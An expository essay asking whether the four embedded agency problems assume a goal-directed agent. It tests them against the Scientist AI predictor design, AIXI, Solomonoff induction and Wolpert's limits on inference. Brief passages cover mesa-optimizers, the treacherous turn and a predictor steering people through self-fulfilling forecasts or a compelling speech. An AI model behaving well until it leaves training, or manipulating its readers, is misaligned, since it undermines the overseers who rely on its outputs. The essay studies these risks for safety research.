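# Whether the embedded agency problems assume an agent with goals

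## The four problems of embedded agency, and what a predictor is

In the theory of rational agents, embedded agency concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, as every person, animal and computer is. The standard mathematical models of a rational agent place it outside that world. In October 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, sorted the open difficulties into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They did so in *Embedded Agents*, the first of a series of illustrated posts. Their longer survey, *Embedded Agency* (2019), covers the four problems in detail.

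Both texts begin with somebody who wants a machine that will achieve a goal in the real world. But a system can reason about the world without pursuing a goal in it. A weather service, for example, publishes the chance of rain without trying to make it rain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, have proposed building very capable AI in roughly this way. Their proposal, called Scientist AI, has at its core a system that returns probabilities and pursues no goals. The system would still run on physical hardware, and people would still read its answers and act on them. It is not obvious how much of a list of problems written for goal-seeking agents applies to such a system.

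### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant introduce embeddedness through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every input would produce in each game it could be, so he must hold all of those games in his head at once. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging atom with no inner workings worth modelling.

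Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because these agents exist outside their world and interact with it only through fixed channels. Their main example from the technical literature is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.

Emmy is playing real life, with no controller separating her from the world. Her decisions are part of the world she is trying to understand. She will do only one thing, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose something better than the alternatives. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. A complete model would have to include all of Emmy, including the model in her head, and so could not fit there. She can also change how she thinks, for better or worse. And because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, problems can arise among her own parts as well as outside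 her.

Demski and Garrabrant use this contrast to identify four features of an embedded agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts resemble the parts of its environment. They warn against treating these features as separate. An agent can improve itself only because it has parts to rearrange, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case nobody can say where its inputs and outputs are.

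### The four problems

**Decision theory** asks how an embedded agent should choose. The usual method, *arg max*, takes a function from actions to rewards and picks the action with the highest reward. Alexei can use it because his game is such a function, but Emmy has only a world in which she will do one particular thing. The sub-problems include logical counterfactuals (what would happen if an agent did B, when it can prove that it will do A), Newcomblike problems (where the world contains copies or good predictions of the agent), extortion and coordination among agents, and logical updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy its earlier self would have committed to, and the open question is how it can do that without knowing all the logical consequences of what it knows.

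**Embedded world-models** is the problem of fitting a good model of the world into something much smaller than the world. The reasoner can no longer assume realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses it considers. Self-reference adds to the difficulty, since a model inside the world can change the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant also include logical uncertainty (not knowing what one's own beliefs imply), mismatches between models at several levels of description, and ontological crises, in which a better model of the world no longer contains the things an agent's old model, or its goal, referred to. Reasoning from inside the world also raises the problems of naturalized induction, which is learning a world-model with oneself in it, and anthropic reasoning, which deals with how many copies of oneself exist.

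The problem of **robust delegation** arises because an agent may need help from something more capable than itself, whether a tool, a successor it builds, or its own later self. The initial agent decides what the successor will be, but the successor is more intelligent. The problem includes Vingean reflection, which is justified trust in a reasoner whose conclusions one cannot predict, and the tiling problem of keeping that trust intact from one version to the next. It also includes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracked something valuable tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. The remaining items are value loading (getting the successor to learn what the initial agent wants), corrigibility (getting it to allow correction) and informed oversight. A human who builds an AI system faces this problem, as does a system that keeps learning for many years.

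**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of making one agent out of parts that do not work against each other. An agent designed to build houses might deliberately create a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, and their goals could then conflict. Conflict can also arise by accident, because a search through a rich enough space of programs may find a program that is itself searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the objective of the search that found it. The open questions include benign induction and benign optimization (learning and searching without producing adversaries), transparency, robustness when one part becomes much stronger than another, and the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has left training.

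Demski and Garrabrant insist that these are sub-problems of a single subject, but all four may not depend on a goal in the same way. The *arg max* recipe needs a reward to maximize, whereas the difficulty of fitting a large world into a small model does not obviously depend on the reasoner having a goal.

### What a predictor is

In this report, a system has a goal when it selects its outputs according to a preference about how the world turns out. A predictor is a system that returns probabilities for statements and was not designed to choose those probabilities for their effects. A predictor can be scored on its accuracy on a fixed set of data without accuracy becoming a goal in this sense, because its outputs don't change the data.

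The ideal that a predictor approximates is the *Bayesian posterior*. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and revises it by Bayes' law when evidence *e* arrives:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The result is the posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with prior probability 1/2 each, and one toss comes up heads. Heads had probability 1 if the coin was two-headed and 1/2 if it was fair, so the posterior probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. The probability that the next toss comes up heads rises from 3/4 to 5/6. Once the prior and the evidence are fixed, nobody's preferences about the coin affect the calculation.

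A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking probability forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best mark by reporting exactly what it believes. The squared-error score is a standard example. A forecaster who announces *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the forecaster's own probability for the event is *q*, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

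which is smallest at *p* = *q*. Demski and Garrabrant use this rule in a small card game. Alice draws a High or Low card, Bob states a probability that it is High, and Bob pays by the squared-error rule, so he does best by giving his true belief. Alice always pays *p*², so she wants his number to be low whatever the card is. Only Alice has a stake in which answer Bob gives. The algebra does depend on *q* staying put while *p* varies. If announcing *p* changes the chance of the event, honest reporting becomes a harder matter, and the answers of interest are then the self-consistent ones, those that remain correct after their own announcement.

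The last term is *causal intervention*, written do(). Seeing people carry umbrellas is evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas does not make it rain. Ordinary conditional probability captures only the first of these facts. In a causal model, each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes and some independent noise. The expression do(*X* = *x*) replaces the equation for *X* with the fixed value *x* and keeps the other equations. This changes the effects of *X* but leaves its causes as they were.

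### The Scientist AI design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more exact version, which has three stages.

The first stage, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization, prepares the data by sorting every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act reports that a named source said something, with the venue and the date. Most ordinary text counts as a communication act by default. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe.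 The record states only that Company X made this claim on a certain date, and the predictor has to assess separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, a text full of ambitions and threats is evidence about its writer, to be explained like any other evidence. Bengio and colleagues intend this to keep the predictor from picking up human drives by imitation.

In the second stage, training pushes a predictor, *Q*, towards the posterior. Write *P*₀ for the prior and *D*ₙ for the dataset of *n* records. The target is

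$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n),$$

and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the predictor's estimate of the probability of *y* given *x*. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when *Q* agrees with *P*ₙ on every query, though they do not fix its exact form. They also require consequence-invariant training, meaning that no predictor earns reward or selection for what its released answers bring about. The predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next.

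*Q* can reach an answer by two routes. It can return a number directly, or it can average over intermediate statements that a second model, the Explainer, proposes as relevant, with *Q* itself supplying all the probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of existing language models, expresses the agreement of the two routes as the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

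If the routes disagree, the answer depends on how somebody happened to break up the question. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct route to be fast but sometimes incoherent, and they add the averaging partly to reduce that incoherence.

The third stage decides what leaves the system. The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, may release an answer, withhold it, or first send it to a guardrail. The guardrail is another predictor of the same kind. It estimates the probability of a harmful event *H* that human designers specified in advance, once under an intervention that releases the answer and once under one that withholds it. It then compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system instead outputs a symbol for "no prediction". For instance, raising the probability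 of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would let it through.

Bengio and colleagues give separate symbols to three objects in this design that are easy to confuse. Suppose a user asks how likely a certain share price is to fall this month. The trained predictor, *Q*, maps the question to a number, say 0.3, which exists only inside a computer. The deployed answer, *Q̃*, is what the user receives. It may be 0.3, a different number if the scaffold has allowed for how the market would react to the forecast, or a refusal. Because this answer is an event in the world, the causal model contains a variable for it, and *Q* can answer questions about that variable. A query that includes do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*) is about what would follow if the system released the value *q*. Bengio and colleagues require that adding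 such a clause change the predictor's probabilities only for the future, not for the past. The guardrailed system, *γ*_Q, is the whole rule that takes any question and returns either a number or a refusal.

The three systems differ in how they respond to consequences. The guardrailed system, by design, withholds answers because of what they would cause. The trained predictor, *Q*, forecasts consequences, but nothing in its training is supposed to favour one outcome over another. A scaffold may also call on other AI models that do pursue goals, so the complete system can be an agent even when *Q* is not, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that "Scientist AI has no goals" is therefore about *Q*.

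Bengio and colleagues describe contextualization only through the requirements it has to meet, without a finished algorithm, and leave its empirical validation to future work. They do not report a trained Scientist AI predictor, and LawZero is still developing one. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the public money announced in September 2026 is to pay for the next phase of LawZero's technical programme, including computing infrastructure. For now, one can examine only whether a system that met the requirements would escape the difficulties of embeddedness.

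Bengio and colleagues do not claim that a predictor would escape all four problems. When they set up their probability model, they remark that the predictor is "itself a part of the world" and that this creates difficulties for the modelling, citing Demski and Garrabrant. They do not specify the difficulties there. Demski and Garrabrant describe the four problems as they arise for Emmy, an agent with a goal. Which of these problems does a predictor also face?

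## Where goals enter the original list

Demski and Garrabrant wrote their list for agents with goals, and whether a given problem carries over to a predictor depends on what the goal contributes to it. Similarly, an engineer may study how steel bends because she wants to build a bridge, and her results will also hold for steel in a sculpture, but her calculation of how many lanes the bridge needs will not carry over.

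### Three ways to presuppose a goal

Sometimes the goal is only the motive for studying a problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the research agenda that the 2018 list grew out of. They wanted to learn how to build agents that reliably pursue the objectives people give them, but one of their problems, naturalized induction, doesn't include an objective. They ask what learning problem a reasoner faces when its environment contains and computes it, which environments do this, how to favour the simpler ones, and how to score the reasoner's success. These questions also apply to a system that only forecasts.

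Other problems cannot be stated without a goal. One, from the same agenda, is ontology identification, the problem of finding what a goal refers to in a world-model built from a different set of concepts. The example is a system rated on how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. "Diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms, but the world-model is a computer program that may not refer to atoms. Without the goal, there is nothing to look for in the model. A user's question about diamonds could replace the goal, but that would be a new problem, and someone would have to show that it is a real one.

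There are also problems that anyone can state without a goal but that do no harm unless the reasoner has something at stake. Suppose a reasoner is certain that it will not do *A*. It then gives *A* probability zero, and the probability of any result *B* given *A* is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty because an agent that compares its options needs the missing number. A forecaster has the same gap in its probabilities, but the gap costs it nothing until somebody asks what would follow from *A*.

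These cases suggest a test, which is to remove the utility function from a problem, along with rewards and any word such as "better" that depends on them, and try to restate the problem for a system that returns probabilities. If it can't be restated, the problem requires a goal. If it can, we still have to ask what goes wrong in the restated version, and for whom. The test removes only the reasoner's goal, so the people who read its forecasts still have goals and may be harmed by a defect that isn't a problem for the predictor. Accuracy can serve as a replacement utility function only where the system's outputs don't change the data that determine its score.

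### The features behind the list

Demski and Garrabrant derived their four problems from four features of an embedded agent, and most of these features clearly don't require goals. For example, a weather service's computers have no sharp boundary with the world, are far smaller than the atmosphere they model, and are made of the same kinds of matter as the world around them.

The exception is the ability to reason about oneself and self-improve, because improvement needs a standard. Emmy judges changes to herself by her goal, so she has to worry about whether a change will help and whether it will alter what she was trying to achieve. For a predictor, the obvious standard is lower error on a fixed set of records, but accuracy can easily become a goal. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks whether an embedded reasoner should score better for building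 new sensors, or for changing its environment so that the environment becomes easier to predict. A reasoner selected for changing its environment in this way would have a preference about how the world turns out. Self-improvement therefore survives the deletion when engineers or a fixed procedure revise the predictor against fixed data, but not when the system picks its own revisions to improve its future scores.

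Demski and Garrabrant trace the differences between Emmy and Alexei largely to Emmy being inside the environment she is trying to optimize, and they describe decision theory as being about embedded optimization. One could therefore object that the features come from a description that already includes a goal. Demski and Garrabrant's closing summary, however, distinguishes world-models, which concern how an embedded agent can think at all, from decision theory, which concerns how it can act.

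The original list puts the difficulties in order. We do not know how to think about environments larger than ourselves. Even where we can, we do not know how to think about the consequences of our actions. Even where we can do that too, we do not know how to think about what we want. And even if we knew that, we would not know how to produce actions that reliably get it. Only the first difficulty involves neither action nor wanting, and the later ones all presuppose some progress on it. On this ordering, a reasoner could face the problem of modelling the world without reaching the problem of what to do in it.

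### Removing the goal from AIXI

The mathematics of AIXI makes the separation exact. At step *k* of a run that ends at step *m*, AIXI chooses its action by the rule

$$a_k := \underbrace{\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}}_{\text{planning}}\;\underbrace{[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]}_{\text{rewards}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{prediction}}$$

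Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *U* is a universal computer, *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The final sum runs over every program that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. The planning part alternates between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action, to find the action with the highest expected total reward.

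Now delete the goal. Without the arg max and the other maximisations, the formula no longer selects an action, and without the bracket it no longer ranks one history above another. The numbers *r* still occur in the final sum, but only as data to predict. Writing *e* (for "percept") for an observation and its reward together, what remains is

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

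a weight for any sequence of percepts, given whatever actions somebody supplies. If the actions go too, the remainder is a pure sequence predictor:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where *x*\* means any output that begins with *x*. This is the Solomonoff mixture, the ideal solution to a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. To find the probability that the symbol *y* comes next, divide ξ(*xy*) by ξ(*x*). Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 13 bits that continues with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 8/9. It makes no difference whether anybody would prefer a 1.

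This deletion reverses a step in the theory's history. As Soares describes it, Hutter kept Solomonoff's range of computable environments and his bias towards simple ones, with minor adjustments, and added a channel for actions. His new idea was to score by total reward instead of accurate prediction, which introduced the goal. Solomonoff's predictor has no goal but is as dualistic as AIXI, so embeddedness is a separate matter from having a goal.

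### Agents that predict themselves

An agent whose model of the world includes the agent itself is a harder case. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, constructed such agents; most of the team work at Google, and Hutter is among them. An ordinary Bayesian agent keeps a probability for each environment it might be in, where an environment is a rule that turns actions into percepts. Their embedded agents keep a probability for each *universe*, a rule that generates the agent's actions and its percepts together. For a history *h*, let *w*(λ | *h*) be the current weight of universe λ. The agent's predictions of its own next action and of the percept that follows are

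$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h),\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

Meulemans and colleagues call the first of these the self-model and the second the environment model. Between the two predictions, the agent updates its weights on its own action:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

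An ordinary Bayesian agent lacks this update, since it revises its beliefs about the environment only when a percept arrives.

The difference appears in a game where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent suspects that the other player runs a program much like its own. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to the one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where they differ. Before acting, it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.5. When it conditions on its own cooperation, it rules out the universes where it defects, and the probability rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The agent's move doesn't affect the other player, but it is evidence about which universe they are in.

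Planning comes on top of these predictions. Meulemans and colleagues replace the self-model with a candidate policy π and choose the policy with the highest expected reward *V*:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi V_{\rho^\pi}(h).$$

In the game, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its own move as evidence would keep the probability at 0.5, value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

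Deleting the rewards and the arg max removes the comparison between 1.6 and 1.4. The step from 0.5 to 0.8 remains, because it uses only conditional probability. A predictor whose records include its own past outputs can therefore learn about the world from those outputs without having goals.

The argument for linking beliefs about oneself to beliefs about the world does not require the agent to have a goal either. Programs may resemble one another because they come from the same base model, or because they found similar solutions to similar tasks. A universe with two similar programs also has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff-style prior over universes always links the two kinds of belief. If the prior instead keeps beliefs about self and world independent, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one.

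The benefit can be measured by accuracy alone. In the game, a forecaster that treated the two players as independent would give each of the four universes a probability of 0.25. If the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome, this forecaster loses 2 bits in every universe. The forecaster with linked beliefs loses 1.3 bits when the players match and 3.3 bits when they differ, for an average of 1.7 bits under its own probabilities. The general theorem guarantees that the linked predictor never does worse on average under its own prior. This guarantee is modest, because a predictor that wrongly expects to meet others like itself can do worse than one with independent beliefs.

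Some parts of the construction are needed only for the planner. It has to evaluate actions to which the self-model may assign zero probability, so Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every history a positive probability, which avoids 0/0. They also have to choose how to calculate the consequences of an action, and they use ordinary conditioning, partly because it opens new routes to cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities. An intervention, do(*a*), would have left the 0.5 unchanged. This choice does not arise for a predictor that only continues a sequence, but it does in the Scientist AI design, where users can put interventions into their questions.

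### Whether the parts come apart

Demski and Garrabrant might object to removing the goal, because they hold that the four problems are aspects of one subject, in which case removing it could change the problems that remain. For AIXI it changes little, because AIXI's environment is the same however AIXI plans. But for an embedded agent, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, the true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on both its planning method and its prior. If the planner is removed, some other process has to produce the outputs, and the remaining predictor has a different history to predict.

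A variant called joint AIXI illustrates how much this can matter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let the Solomonoff mixture predict actions and percepts as a single sequence, then have the agent choose actions that maximise reward. A computer program can approximate the mixture and every hypothesis in it from below, but not the maximising agent's behaviour. The agent therefore lies outside its own set of hypotheses, which is a failure of realizability.

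The usual guarantees then no longer hold, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case. They show that in an environment that copies each action back as the next percept, the mixture never converges to the copying rule for some uncomputable sequences of actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. They also show that the mixture does learn deterministic environments, including the copying one, after a standard normalisation that makes it a proper probability distribution.

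If some computable process supplies the actions instead, Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies, and the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities. The apparent difficulty with prediction therefore came from the maximisation. Meulemans and colleagues keep the planner and enlarge its set of hypotheses to include agents of its own kind, using either a reflective oracle or a related construction they developed.

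Removing the goal can also make matters harder. AIXI may act to learn from the result, whereas a predictor with no goal has to learn from whatever records other people collect. The objection therefore means that the difficulty of the restated problems has to be worked out afresh for a predictor, since results about agents may overstate or understate it. It does not show that the restated problems are empty.

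The origin of the list raises a further doubt, because Demski and Garrabrant call it largely a refactoring of the problems in an earlier agenda, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in December 2014. Some of the problems, including naturalized induction, kept their old names. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, realistic world-models and value learning. Soares and Fallenstein organised the agenda around three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes.

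The list's stated purpose changed more than its contents did. Soares and Fallenstein presented their problems as worth understanding in order to align AI systems. Demski and Garrabrant present theirs as parts of a mystery about how the world works, and prefer to approach them out of curiosity. They worry that researchers are using the wrong basic concepts to think about agency, and do not predict that some future machine will fail because it is bad at counterfactuals. On that account, the engineer in their opening, who wants a goal achieved, is mostly there as motivation.

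But they also explain that the researchers drew up both lists by asking which aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing. Optimization was both what they were curious about and why they were curious. Deleting the utility function can therefore show which of their problems a predictor inherits, but it can't reveal a difficulty that only predictors have, because the researchers weren't looking for one.

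## Whether an embedded predictor is a coherent category

Removing the utility function from the statement of a problem doesn't show that any real system could fit what remains. If nobody ever reads a forecaster's answers and they change nothing, the forecaster seems to stand outside the world, like Alexei with his controller unplugged, and calling it embedded adds nothing. When people do read the answers and act on them, each answer changes the world, and a system that changes the world through its outputs looks like an agent. If both points are right, every predictor is either dualistic or an agent, and a list of problems for embedded predictors would apply to nothing.

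### A forecaster whose answers go unread

A reasoner is embedded because it is part of the world it models, not because it influences that world. A computer in a locked room, with a screen nobody reads, is as much a part of its world as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy is of hers. Its circuits warm the room, so a complete forecast of the room's temperature would have to include the heat from computing the forecast.

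David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that being inside the world limits what a device can predict, whether or not anybody uses its predictions. He began with the set *U* of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, and defined a device as a pair of functions on *U*, without ranking the histories. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in history *u*, including the question put to it. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

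Let Γ be some fact about the universe that varies between histories, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ equal γ?":

$$X(u)=x\;\Rightarrow\;Y(u)=f_\gamma(\Gamma(u)),$$

where *f*_γ is 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ and −1 otherwise. The guarantee has to cover every history in which the device has that setup.

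Wolpert's theorem is that for every device there is a yes-or-no fact that it can't infer. To prove it, let Γ be the opposite of the device's conclusion, so that Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), and ask whether Γ equals 1. The correct answer is 1 when Γ is 1 and −1 when Γ is −1, so it is Γ(*u*) itself. However the device is set up, answering correctly would require *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible because *Y*(*u*) is either 1 or −1.

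The fact in question can be an ordinary physical one. Suppose a computer in a classical, deterministic universe will display an answer at noon. Take all the states of the universe at noon in which the screen shows "yes", and use the laws of physics to work out which states they lead to at one o'clock. Then ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set at one o'clock. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside. The computer is wrong either way, however long it runs, and even if its programmers stored the correct answer in its memory. The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power. According to a later treatment of the same theory, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), such limits would hold even in a finite classical universe.

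The theorem still allows weather forecasts. For any single fact, some possible device infers it, and a second computer might correctly answer the question that the first can't. But two computers can't both infer each other if people can set up each one independently of the other. Suppose the first must answer "Will the second say yes?" and the second must answer "Will the first say no?" The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

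Wolpert also gives a probabilistic version. Answers are coded as 1 or -1, and a device's accuracy is the average product of its answer and the correct answer, using the best setup for each question. A device that is always right scores 1, and one that answers by tossing a coin scores 0. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, independent of the other's, then the product of their accuracies at inferring each other is at most 1/4. They could each reach 1/2, for example.

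The same mathematics covers instruments that observe the present and archives that record the past, which few people would call agents. It also separates inferring a fact from controlling it. A thermometer can correctly report whether the air is above freezing without affecting the air. To control the temperature, a device would need one setup that makes the air warmer than freezing and another that makes it colder, with a correct display in each case. Every device that controls a fact also infers it, but a device can infer a fact without controlling it. Wolpert's devices are simpler than real forecasters, and his definition of control doesn't mention preferences. But within his theory, a device can be part of the world, and limited by that, without controlling anything.

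### Prediction from within

Philosophers have reached similar conclusions from different arguments. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine could not predict all of its own future states, even under classical physics. Jenann Ismael has used the limits on predicting a system from inside it to explain why the future seems open to us. *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, 2023) examines her arguments.

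One limit comes from location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reasoner can't yet know about sufficiently distant events, although these may affect it later. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate this with a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded. The radiation travels towards Earth as fast as any news of it, so the sky looks normal until the radiation arrives. A computer with no goals would get no more warning than anybody else.

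Ismael's other limit is that a device that controls what it will do can defeat any prediction of its own behaviour, so it can't reliably predict the parts of the world that its behaviour affects. In her example, an AI is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", and either answer is wrong, as in Wolpert's proof. Ismael traces the general difficulty to control, but Wolpert makes only the weaker assumption that the answer is part of the world. A predictor could therefore face this difficulty without being an agent.

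Braddon-Mitchell and Miller add that a finite machine can't predict itself in full detail, for much the same reason that no complete model of the world fits in Emmy's head. But they point out that rough predictions are still possible, as long as the prediction doesn't affect the process it is about. In their example, Pippa is deliberating over whether to leave Michigan for a job in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet is sure that Pippa will stay but keeps this to herself, so her opinion doesn't affect the decision. Pippa may predict the same thing about herself during a tea break and then go back to deliberating as before.

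The difficulty therefore arises only for questions whose true answers depend on the answer given. The price of a share may depend on what a computer displays, unlike the boiling point of a compound. Some of these questions can still be answered correctly. Wolpert rejects an earlier informal claim that no prediction about a person's future can allow for the effect of that person learning it. His reason is that engineers routinely design control systems that take such effects into account.

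A counterpart to Ismael's question, whether the answer the device is about to display is "yes", causes the opposite problem, because either answer would be correct if displayed. The device's honesty therefore doesn't determine which answer it gives. If the two answers have different effects on the world, whatever does determine the answer also determines which effects occur.

### Whether influence amounts to agency

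The online post *Predictors as Agents* describes a model trained to predict the future input of a video camera in an AI laboratory, and scored by how well its predictions match what the camera later records. The researchers consult the predictions, which therefore affect what the camera sees. A sufficiently capable model will learn this, and to be accurate it has to make self-consistent predictions, meaning ones that still come true after the researchers consult them. There may be many of these, and some futures are easier to predict in detail than others. The post originally concluded that the model would settle on whichever self-consistent prediction scored best, and so would steer the laboratory towards predictable futures.

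In the post's example, Bob suspects his coworker Alice of plotting against him and checks the model. If it predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. In an extreme version, the model finds a speech that makes people repeat it and then behave very predictably.

The post now opens with its author's retraction. Suppose the model announces the quarrel 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30% of the time, and that each announcement comes true. The camera then records quarrels 70% of the time. Write *p* for the model's probability of a quarrel and *r* for the frequency of quarrels in its data. Its expected loss in bits, under the logarithmic score, is

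$$L(p,r)=-r\log_2 p-(1-r)\log_2(1-p).$$

With *r* fixed at 0.7, the best value of *p* is 0.7, which the model already has. Training may teach it more about how quarrels and reconciliations unfold, but doesn't push it towards predicting either one. A process that accounted for the effect of *p* on *r* would instead minimize *L*(*p*, *p*), which is 0.88 bits at *p* = 0.7 and falls to zero if the model always predicts the same outcome. The author now expects simpler self-consistent predictions to get more weight, because models learn them more readily, but no longer expects the model to optimize in the sense the post first described.

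The retraction covers ordinary training on the recorded data, but people can reintroduce the problem when they choose between models. Suppose a model loses a further 5 bits when predicting the details of a quarrel and 1 bit when predicting the details of a reconciliation. A model that announces quarrels 70% of the time loses an average of 3.8 bits on these details, and one that announces them 30% of the time loses 2.2. An engineer who compared the two models' records in use would keep the second, and so select for reconciliation. This outcome is pleasant, but the same procedure would also favour the speech.

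*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* prompted a dispute about how predictors are built. A critic pointed out that engineers normally fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate. The reply was that the model that fits the data best may itself be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses outputs for their results, because such systems are more general. This is a subsystem alignment problem, since it concerns what a search for good predictors might find. Finding a consequentialist wouldn't make the category of embedded predictors incoherent.

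A broader claim is that an oracle, a system that only answers questions, is as much an agent as any other system once people follow its advice. One way to test this is to change how people respond to the answers. Suppose a system estimates the chance that a bridge has a crack, and the city closes the bridge if the estimate is high. An agent that preferred the bridge to stay open would give a low estimate. If the city instead closed bridges with low estimates, the agent would give a high one. A predictor would give the same estimate under either policy, because the policy doesn't affect whether there is a crack. The change in policy would instead change whether the bridge stays open. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* likewise defines predictors by their training and operation, as models trained on predictive loss that work like a Bayesian update. The test is less clear for self-fulfilling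 answers, since a predictor's answer may also change with people's responses, although it would change because different answers had become true.

Critics can still object that the difference lies only in how people label the outputs. A program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, and it becomes a player when somebody makes it play the highest-rated move. This is true of the chess program, whose ratings already measure progress towards a win. A predictor could estimate the probability of winning after each move, and one more line of code could choose the move with the highest probability. The complete program would then have a goal, but the component that estimates the probabilities would be unchanged, just as a complete Scientist AI system can be an agent when *Q* is not.

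### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky made an influential distinction between tools and agents. In his account, both calculate which action would maximize some parameter. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the calculation. Google Maps, for instance, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and tricking the driver would serve no purpose. A predictor does even less, because it doesn't look for a best action.

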